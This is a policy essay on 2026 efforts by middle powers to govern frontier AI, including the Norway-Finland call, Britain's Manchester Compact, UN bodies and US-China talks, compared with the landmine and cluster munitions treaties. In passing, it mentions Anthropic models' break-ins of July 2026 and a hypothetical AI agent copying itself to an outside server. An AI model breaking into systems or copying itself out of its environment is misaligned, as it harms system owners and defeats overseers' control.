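The call is much more specific than the New Delhi Declaration, which more than four times as many countries endorsed. It describes recent failures, demands tests before release and raises the possibility of an international institution. This supports the sceptics' view that wide endorsement dilutes content. The comparison is imperfect because India's summit had a broader subject and the security breaches of July 2026 happened between the two texts.

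Even so, the call is a declaration that sets no date, and no signatory promises to pass a law or refuse an untested model. The first request is oddly addressed to companies, although only a government can make a test mandatory. The EU already requires developers by law to have their models evaluated, and the other signatories could have promised to do the same but did not. The text also does not connect its demands to assets such as Dutch chip-printing machines or Emirati data centres.

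The third request depends on capability thresholds that do not yet exist. Ministers hoped to agree on some after the Seoul summit but failed. An institution that brings states together when AI crosses a threshold would need a precise definition of that threshold and someone to measure models against it.

The call led to the online meeting in October, hosted by Norway and Finland, where Singapore's prime minister proposed a trial system for reporting AI incidents. The trial would put part of the second request into practice. It would probably be the most useful result so far if the governments start it and developers supply the reports.

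Poorer countries had a different worry. Pakistan supported calls to pace the development of frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). South Korea's president, who was not among the original signatories, proposed in his speech a Global AI Hub that would give every country access to the technology's basic benefits. The organisers had anticipated Pakistan's objection, since their text opposes widening the gap between countries. Whether that reassures Pakistan will depend on who gets to carry out the tests.

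### The Manchester Compact

Britain did not sign the call in September, but that week its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, describes this as a pitch for Britain to be an honest broker. Signing would have meant backing a new international institution, which Washington opposes, so not signing may have seemed useful for that role.

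Burnham gave details on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament who question the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for what he calls the Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
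- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and developers keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third guardrails could become duties that outsiders can check. A compact might, for example, set a deadline for reporting incidents or list the information that an evaluator must receive. Burnham suggested that the experts could work inside the laboratories, which would give them better access than most government testers have now. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first guardrail for very capable systems, and the fourth is too general to test.

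*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript of the exchange. Burnham told the committee that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and was moving into a "convening role". He presented the principles as the start of a conversation. He also quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute said it was highly uncertain about this. The letter gives Burnham a reason to act soon that does not depend on the developers' statements.

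Liam Byrne, the member of parliament who had raised the subject, pointed to a practical obstacle. He said Anthropic had recently blacked out much of what an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people at the laboratories were worried and wanted governments to intervene. A company may want industry-wide rules and still protect its own information until those rules exist.

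The compact has some practical support. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The British budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, though the announcement does not give the share for testing.

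Britain has also kept a smaller promise of this kind. Many countries had become interested in the institute after it examined the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. At a briefing in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would publish guidance on evaluation at the network's July meeting (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*). Britain published the guidance at that meeting.

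Burnham has put international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. This order would spare companies a set of British rules that might later have to change. But it could weaken his position, because Britain would be asking other governments for commitments that it has not imposed on developers at home, including Google DeepMind in London. A British law on incident reporting would make the proposal more credible and could serve as a model text.

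The other is the choice of the G20. It includes the United States, China, the EU and most of the largest economies, so an agreement there would reach nearly all frontier developers. But it works by consensus, and any member can hold up a text. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. One year is a short time to negotiate with eighteen other countries and two regional unions.

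### Whether Britain needs both great powers

Krasodomski argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but only if the United States and China take part. This is hard to dispute for that particular risk, because rules in Britain, Canada and Kenya will not stop an American or Chinese laboratory from building a system it cannot control, and the consequences may spread to other countries.

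The argument for seeking American and Chinese consent applies less well to other parts of the compact. Governments can share incident reports, train evaluators and agree on what they will require before buying a model without asking either country. The EU already imposes obligations on American developers that sell there. If Britain required American and Chinese consent for everything, it would give each country a veto, and the New Delhi text is an example of how little may then remain in an agreement.

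Britain could pursue the compact's demands in two stages. All G20 members might accept a short statement on human control, while a smaller group adopted detailed rules on incidents and testing that others could adopt later. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes growing interest in cooperation among middle powers and argues that Britain should encourage it, which would suit the second stage. But governments might celebrate the statement and lose interest in the rules.

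### Proposals for a treaty

In September 2026, several leaders and company heads went beyond voluntary texts and called for binding agreements or new institutions. Their proposals differ in scope and in how much they would require of the great powers.

| Proposed by | Form | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | UN convention on AI | A common international legal framework |
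| Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan | UN framework convention | Common rules and testing standards; possibly a new institution |
| Signatories of the September call | Institution created by UN members | Standards, verification, and meetings when AI crosses capability thresholds |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Narrow agreements open to all countries | For example, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |

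None of these proposals is a draft that a parliament could ratify. Jahangir and Hendrix quote Erdoğan's remark that a legal framework was "long overdue", which expresses urgency but gives few terms. Singapore's idea of a framework convention is more practical. States that join one accept general duties first and add detailed protocols later, so they can begin before they agree on thresholds or penalties, though they may never adopt the protocols.

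Amodei made his proposal at the Security Council meeting that France organised on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted systems for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's conduct. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons has the best chance of including the United States and China, because neither gains by letting terrorists make them. The ban would barely affect the race between developers, and it would be hard to verify because the same model may help develop both vaccines and weapons.

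A treaty among middle powers without the great powers would need some way to influence companies outside its members' territory. According to Leicht, the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI consider threats to digital infrastructure necessary. Few governments would make such threats, and the signatories of the September call did not come close to doing so. A treaty that set conditions for access to its members' markets would be more plausible.

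Research on what middle powers could do is only beginning to receive substantial funding. Astralis Foundation closed its $10 million call for proposals on 23 October, and most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. It is seeking research on how middle powers can use their leverage to make AI safer and how they can help the great powers coordinate. Its advisers include Bengio, who favours international agreements on safety, and Leicht, who has criticised much of the campaign for them. Few results will be ready before Britain has to write its compact.

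### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

All governments can discuss AI at the UN, whether or not they belong to a coalition. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence, and the UN's yearly Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

In its preliminary report, the panel identified more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and adopted by companies. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) summarises the report's list of harms, which includes AI-made images of child sexual abuse, the environmental cost of data centres, and the lack of reliable ways to evaluate AI agents. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also leads the International AI Safety Report, which should make it easier to keep the two bodies of work from contradicting each other. Governments might still wonder why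 they need both, and the best answer is probably that the UN panel has a mandate from the General Assembly.

Participants in Geneva proposed a "Dialogue of Dialogues", a hub that would connect existing initiatives without regulating anyone. Chatham House compares it to the UN's climate science panel, its aviation agency and the World Health Organization. The comparison to the climate panel is fair, but the comparison to the aviation agency overstates the hub's likely authority, because governments have treaty duties connected with international aviation standards and the hub would create none.

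Costa Rica suggested a goal of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing models in several languages. A company that had documented its model for Brazil, for instance, would not have to start again for Kenya. A host can help countries reach such agreements without penalties, because these are coordination problems. The network's tests and the OECD questionnaire already cover much of the necessary work.

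Chatham House acknowledges that the hub could not bind the United States or China. Chan and Alden, of the foreign policy think tank at the London School of Economics, warn more broadly that competing systems led by the G7 and by China could split standards, and that new bodies such as the UN panel could have little substance. The UN's strength is that governments outside the groups of wealthy countries can take part. But it adds another forum to the many that already exist, and an official from a small country may have to choose between attending the meetings and doing the work agreed there.

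### When Washington and Beijing talk directly

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Burnham deliberately used Trump's word when he called for "global guardrails" at the end of that month.

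The efforts of 2026 overlap in subject but involve different governments.

| | Led by | Main purpose | The great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for control of frontier AI | Norway, Finland | Testing, shared incident reports, a possible institution | Neither had signed by 22 September |
| Manchester Compact | Britain | Human control, transparency, independent checks | Both belong to the G20; Britain must win their support |
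| UN Global Dialogue | The UN's members | Connecting national and regional rules | United States absent at the launch; neither can be bound |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Warning of incidents that threaten security | Both take part |

Washington and Beijing can arrange direct talks when they want to, which removes one reason for having a neutral host, to bring them together. In direct talks, they can also discuss military secrets that neither would reveal to Singapore or Norway.

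The two governments still need to agree on what counts as an incident. If an AI agent copied itself to an outside server and someone deleted the copy within an hour, one government might consider that a dangerous escape and the other a routine fault. At the Security Council, Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared reporting system, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted faster and more accurate ways to report and classify incidents. If Singapore's trial produces workable categories, the two governments could adopt them without either accepting the other's.

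A bilateral channel between the great powers also excludes other countries. If an American model disrupted Canadian hospitals, the United States would have no duty under the channel to warn Canada, which would need its own arrangement. Cloud servers, customers and victims will often be in third countries, which may notice an incident before either great power does. Their reports could make the channel more useful.

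Middle powers could also take on verification, since neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to let the other's inspectors examine a laboratory. Inspectors from a third country might be more acceptable, though both governments would have to trust them with commercial and military secrets. China would see Britain and Canada as poor candidates because they are close American allies. Singapore has good relations with both the United States and China but less experience of examining unreleased models.

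The direct talks therefore leave third-party hosts with plenty of technical work, but less of the diplomatic prominence that Burnham seems to want. If everything is left to the two powers, they might also settle on rules that protect them from each other but overlook harm elsewhere, and the countries affected would learn the terms afterwards. Middle powers that have already agreed on their own definitions and tests will be better placed to ask for changes.

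### The coalitions and the five tests

None of the coalition efforts depends on Canada, so they would probably continue if Carney lost interest. Norway and Finland brought governments together again within six weeks of launching their call, and the UN Dialogue is supposed to meet every year. The Manchester Compact is still a proposal, and the first real test of whether it recurs will come in 2028, when another country holds the G20 presidency.

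There are few products that others can use. Britain's promised standards and Singapore's incident categories are the best prospects, and both come from governments with technical staff. The UN panel's report is already useful as an overview of existing rules. The September call provides wording that other leaders can quote, but it contains no instructions for developers on how to test a model.

There is very little evidence that these efforts have changed conduct, partly because they are so recent. Neither Canada nor the other signatories committed to a new law by signing. A good early sign would be a signatory, particularly one outside the EU, requiring testing before it buys frontier models. That would also show whether its government would go without a model that failed.

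Nobody is assigned to check what the signatories do. Norway and Finland could publish a yearly table of national laws, incident reports and spending on evaluation, which would cost little and would not need American or Chinese approval. Burnham's plan covers checking in more detail, but the checks would apply to developers, and a government could support them abroad while delaying them at home.

A coalition can form and hold meetings without either great power. It could probably also obtain more information from developers that want to sell in its members' markets. It would be less able to control how fast frontier AI develops, and the adviser in Ottawa was right about that. Twenty-one countries asking for a pause would have more influence than Canada alone, but without a credible threat to their own access or the developers' sales, they would most likely get the same answer.

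## Treaties that middle powers made without the great powers

Canada and Norway both signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI. Each had previously led other states in banning a weapon by treaty without the United States, Russia or China. Canada did so for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and Norway for cluster munitions in 2008. Members of both treaties destroyed large stockpiles, but some countries near Russia have withdrawn since 2025.

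### How the landmine ban came about

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on or touches them, so they can kill farmers and children long after a war. In the mid-1990s, governments tried to restrict them through UN talks in which every state had to agree. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes the resulting limits as modest, because the states that used mines most would not accept more. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted a total ban. A group of governments then left the UN talks and made their own treaty in six steps:

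1. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. At the end of the meeting he challenged governments to return in fourteen months and sign a treaty that they had yet to negotiate.
2. A core group of small and middle-sized states, including Austria, Belgium, Norway and South Africa, prepared the negotiations. Austria wrote the draft text.
3. Negotiators finished the treaty in Oslo in September 1997. The United States wanted to keep using mines on the Korean peninsula, but the others refused to make an exception.
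4. In October the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize, which added to the pressure on governments to sign.
5. On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China did not.
6. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, after 40 countries had ratified it.

The organisers could refuse the exception the United States wanted because they did not need its consent. The treaty could take effect with ratifications from any 40 states, so no great power could delay it by staying out. India made the opposite choice with the New Delhi Declaration and put wide support first.

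### What the ban achieved

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may never use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. Canada destroyed its 92,551 mines in the year it signed. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a yearly report by the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reports that 94 members have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines.

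Some members have missed their deadlines. Greece should have destroyed its stockpiled mines by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, but both still had some in 2025. Clearing mined land has been even slower. Of the 32 members with current clearance deadlines, 26 had been working to clear their land for at least 20 years.

The treaty now has 162 members. In 2025 the monitor listed 12 countries outside it that made anti-personnel mines or had not ruled out making them, and found that only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing them. Singapore is also on the list, so both it and South Korea, two of the most active hosts of AI safety cooperation, have kept the option of making mines.

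Casualties have risen despite the ban. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 10 percent more than the year before. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives figures of 1,891 for Myanmar and 1,602 for Syria. Neither country belongs to the treaty, and together they had half of the world's recorded casualties. Many of the Syrian victims were people returning home after the civil war. The total is therefore a poor measure of members' compliance, but it shows how much harm can continue when the worst-affected countries stay out of a treaty.

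### American restraint outside the treaty

The United States is the best evidence that the ban influenced a country that never joined. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the United States used anti-personnel mines only once after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also produced no new mines, exported none until 2024 and gave more money for clearing mines than any other country.

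The treaty did not cause all of this, because the American moratorium on exports began in 1992, five years before the signing. But the timing of a later decision suggests that the treaty had some influence. Just Security notes that in June 2014, on the last day of the treaty's review conference in Mozambique, the United States announced an immediate end to production and promised to look for a way to join.

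Later presidents changed the landmine policy repeatedly. Donald Trump's first administration allowed production and wider use again in 2020, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank. Joe Biden restored most of the limits in 2022, but two years later he decided to send mines to Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*.

A memorandum from the Department of War (2025) then removed all geographic limits on the use of mines and let senior commanders authorise them. It still forbids mines that do not switch themselves off, and requires active mines to be built to self-destruct within 30 days. For its legal obligations, the memorandum cites the UN protocol on mines rather than the Ottawa Treaty. The United States has joined that protocol, the weaker agreement that campaigners had rejected, and is still bound by it.

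### The withdrawals near Russia

Five countries left the landmine treaty after Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed their view of their security. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland intend to produce millions. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, criticises the Finnish plan as a danger to civilians.

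These withdrawals were lawful because none of the five countries was at war. A member in an armed conflict cannot leave until the conflict ends. At UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), a speaker explained that the treaty also allows no reservations or unilateral exemptions. Ukraine nevertheless told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and the monitor has found growing signs that it uses mines. The rule against leaving in wartime may have given Russia's neighbours a reason to leave while they still could.

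At their December 2025 meeting, the remaining members expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals and rejected Ukraine's suspension. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text was too weak. The members could do little else about the withdrawals because they had no penalty for a lawful exit.

Canada's mine ban treaty lost about 3 percent of its members, while Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined. The countries that left had the strongest military reason to want mines. The treaty had lasted more than 25 years without the great powers when the conduct of one of them, Russia, drove some members out. Proximity to Russia does not fully explain the departures, because Finland left but Norway, which also borders Russia and launched the September call on AI with Finland, stayed.

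### Cluster munitions and the Oslo process

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area, many of which fail to explode at first. UN talks on banning them failed for the same reason as the talks on mines. Norway invited 49 countries to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them agreed to work towards a ban. Governments adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008 and began signing it in Oslo that December. It entered into force in August 2010.

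The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 112 full members. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) records that 42 of them have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million smaller explosives. Human Rights Watch (2026) found no confirmed use by any member since 2008. In May 2026 someone used cluster munitions in Mali, a member, but researchers could not establish who.

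Countries outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions have changed less. All 18 countries that still make cluster munitions, or reserve the right to, are non-members. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, including 927 in Ukraine, where both Russia and Ukraine have used them. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

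In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the withdrawal unprecedented for a global humanitarian treaty. At least 47 countries condemned the decision, but Lithuania also left the landmine treaty nine months later. A press release from Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) quoted a campaigner warning of a wider "domino effect". No other country has left the cluster convention so far.

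An American plan may test the treaty's members more directly. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a proposal to deliver almost 50,000 cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine, partly through private companies from Bulgaria. Bulgaria is a member, so allowing the delivery would be hard to reconcile with the treaty's ban on transfers.

### The summits on military AI

Middle powers have also tried to lead on the military use of AI. The Netherlands began a series of summits on the subject in 2023, and South Korea hosted the next one, with Singapore as co-host. The summits produced non-binding texts that set out practices for armed forces that most governments already accept, such as using AI in line with the laws of war.

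| Summit | Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 countries | No | No |

Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the American and Chinese delegations in Spain were also much smaller than those in South Korea. They suggest that governments unsure of their relations with Washington found it hard to sign statements that a great power might oppose. The endorsement totals fit this explanation, though three summits are too few to prove it. The total hardly changed when China declined to endorse the 2024 text, but it fell by about 40 percent when the United States also stayed out.

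Horowitz and Kahn want the middle powers to continue anyway, by offering training and practical rules to smaller armed forces. They accept that this would make broad agreement less likely. The approach would also bring the summits closer to the Ottawa model, in which the organisers worked with willing governments without waiting for the rest.

The two treaties have done much better on the five tests than the summits have, mainly because their members gave up weapons that others could count.

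| | Landmine treaty | Cluster munitions treaty | Military AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurs | Yearly meetings of members | Regular meetings; third review conference in Laos in 2026 | Three summits, each in a different country |
| Product others use | Binding treaty | Binding treaty | Three voluntary texts |
| Changes conduct | More than 55 million mines destroyed | 1.49 million munitions destroyed | No clear evidence |
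| Gets checked | Yearly reports by campaigners | Yearly reports by campaigners; only about half of members report regularly | No enforcement |
| Survives without the great powers | Yes, but five members left under pressure from Russia | Yes, but one member left | Continues with far fewer endorsers |

### Comparing the weapons with frontier AI

Whether these treaties are a good model for AI depends on five features of the thing that members agree to control.

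| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | 12 actual or possible producers outside the treaty in 2025 | 18 outside the treaty | A few companies, mostly American or Chinese |
| Visibility of violations | High | High | High for some misuse, low for training |
| Military value | Low for many members, high near Russia | Low for many members, high in the war in Ukraine | High and growing |
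| Stigma | Strong, but weakening in eastern Europe | Strong among members | Strong for a few uses only |
| Did members hold it? | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row shows the biggest difference. Suppose a treaty's members cause a share *s* of the harm from a technology and then stop completely. If the treaty also leads non-members to reduce their share by a proportion *c*, total harm falls by *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*. With invented values of 40 percent for *s* and 20 percent for *c*, harm falls by 52 percent. If members cause none of the harm, it falls by only 20 percent, all from cuts by non-members.

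The landmine ban could achieve a lot even if no country outside it changed its behavior, because its members had tens of millions of mines to destroy. A cleared field in Croatia is also safe whatever Russia does in Ukraine. In AI, middle powers have no frontier developers to restrain, and a dangerous model built abroad can harm them. *s* is therefore close to zero for risks that come from training. It is larger for risks that come from use, because governments and companies in middle powers choose which models to buy and what to let them do.

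AI could be easier to control than mines because there are few frontier developers. Almost anyone can make a simple mine, and improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type. Training a frontier model requires scarce chips and very large data centres. But with so few developers, each one that stays outside a treaty matters more, and a developer that publishes its model's weights gives up much of its control over who uses them.

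Many violations of the weapons treaties are also visible. Mines leave wounds, fragments and live explosives that experts can identify, though who laid them is sometimes disputed. In 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their border, and Cambodia denied it. Training an AI model in secret leaves no such evidence for outsiders. Even Anthropic was late to discover its own models' break-ins of July 2026. Releasing a model is much easier to observe, so a rule requiring published tests before a sale would be easier to check than a limit on training.

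In terms of military value, the mine ban is a poor precedent for frontier AI. Many governments could do without mines in peacetime, so joining the ban required little sacrifice, which is consistent with the argument about shallow treaties. Russia's neighbours left once mines looked useful for their defence. The American memorandum gives the same military rationale, that mines slow an attacker while requiring fewer soldiers and less ammunition. Frontier AI helps with hacking, intelligence and weapons design and has great commercial value, so a government that gave it up would feel the loss immediately.

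The stigma attached to landmines and cluster munitions can be only partly reproduced for AI. Campaigners could present the landmine as a weapon that mostly hurt civilians, and few people needed one in their daily lives. No government voted against the yearly UN resolution supporting the landmine treaty until Russia did in 2023, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2024* (2024). The equivalent resolution on cluster munitions still received 138 votes in favor in December 2025, including 25 from countries outside the treaty, but the United States joined Russia in voting against it, which it had never done before. More than a billion people use AI, often with good results, so a campaign against the whole technology would have much less support. AI-generated sexual images of children and AI help with biological weapons are better targets, because almost nobody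 defends them in public.

### The best argument for the precedent

Those who think the landmine treaty is a valid precedent can point out that it affected the United States, which never signed it. American forces stopped using almost all anti-personnel mines for two decades, though no inspector or penalty forced them to. AI companies should be easier to influence than an army because American developers want foreign customers, so a shared purchasing rule could influence them even if the US government did not take part.

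The withdrawals also weaken this argument less than they seem to, because mines that Finland or Poland destroyed years ago cannot injure anyone now, even if both countries build new ones. An AI agreement that lasted ten years could likewise be worth having if the technology was most dangerous during those years.

This reply is persuasive about purchasing rules but less so about frontier development. American restraint on mines began before the treaty, required the United States to give up fairly little, and ended when its government decided that mines were useful again. A purchasing rule would cost American companies money, so Washington would have more reason to oppose it than it had to oppose Canada's ban. The precedent therefore best supports a treaty governing which models its members buy and how they use them. It gives little reason to expect such a treaty to persuade the United States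 or China to stop training a model that country considered essential to its security.
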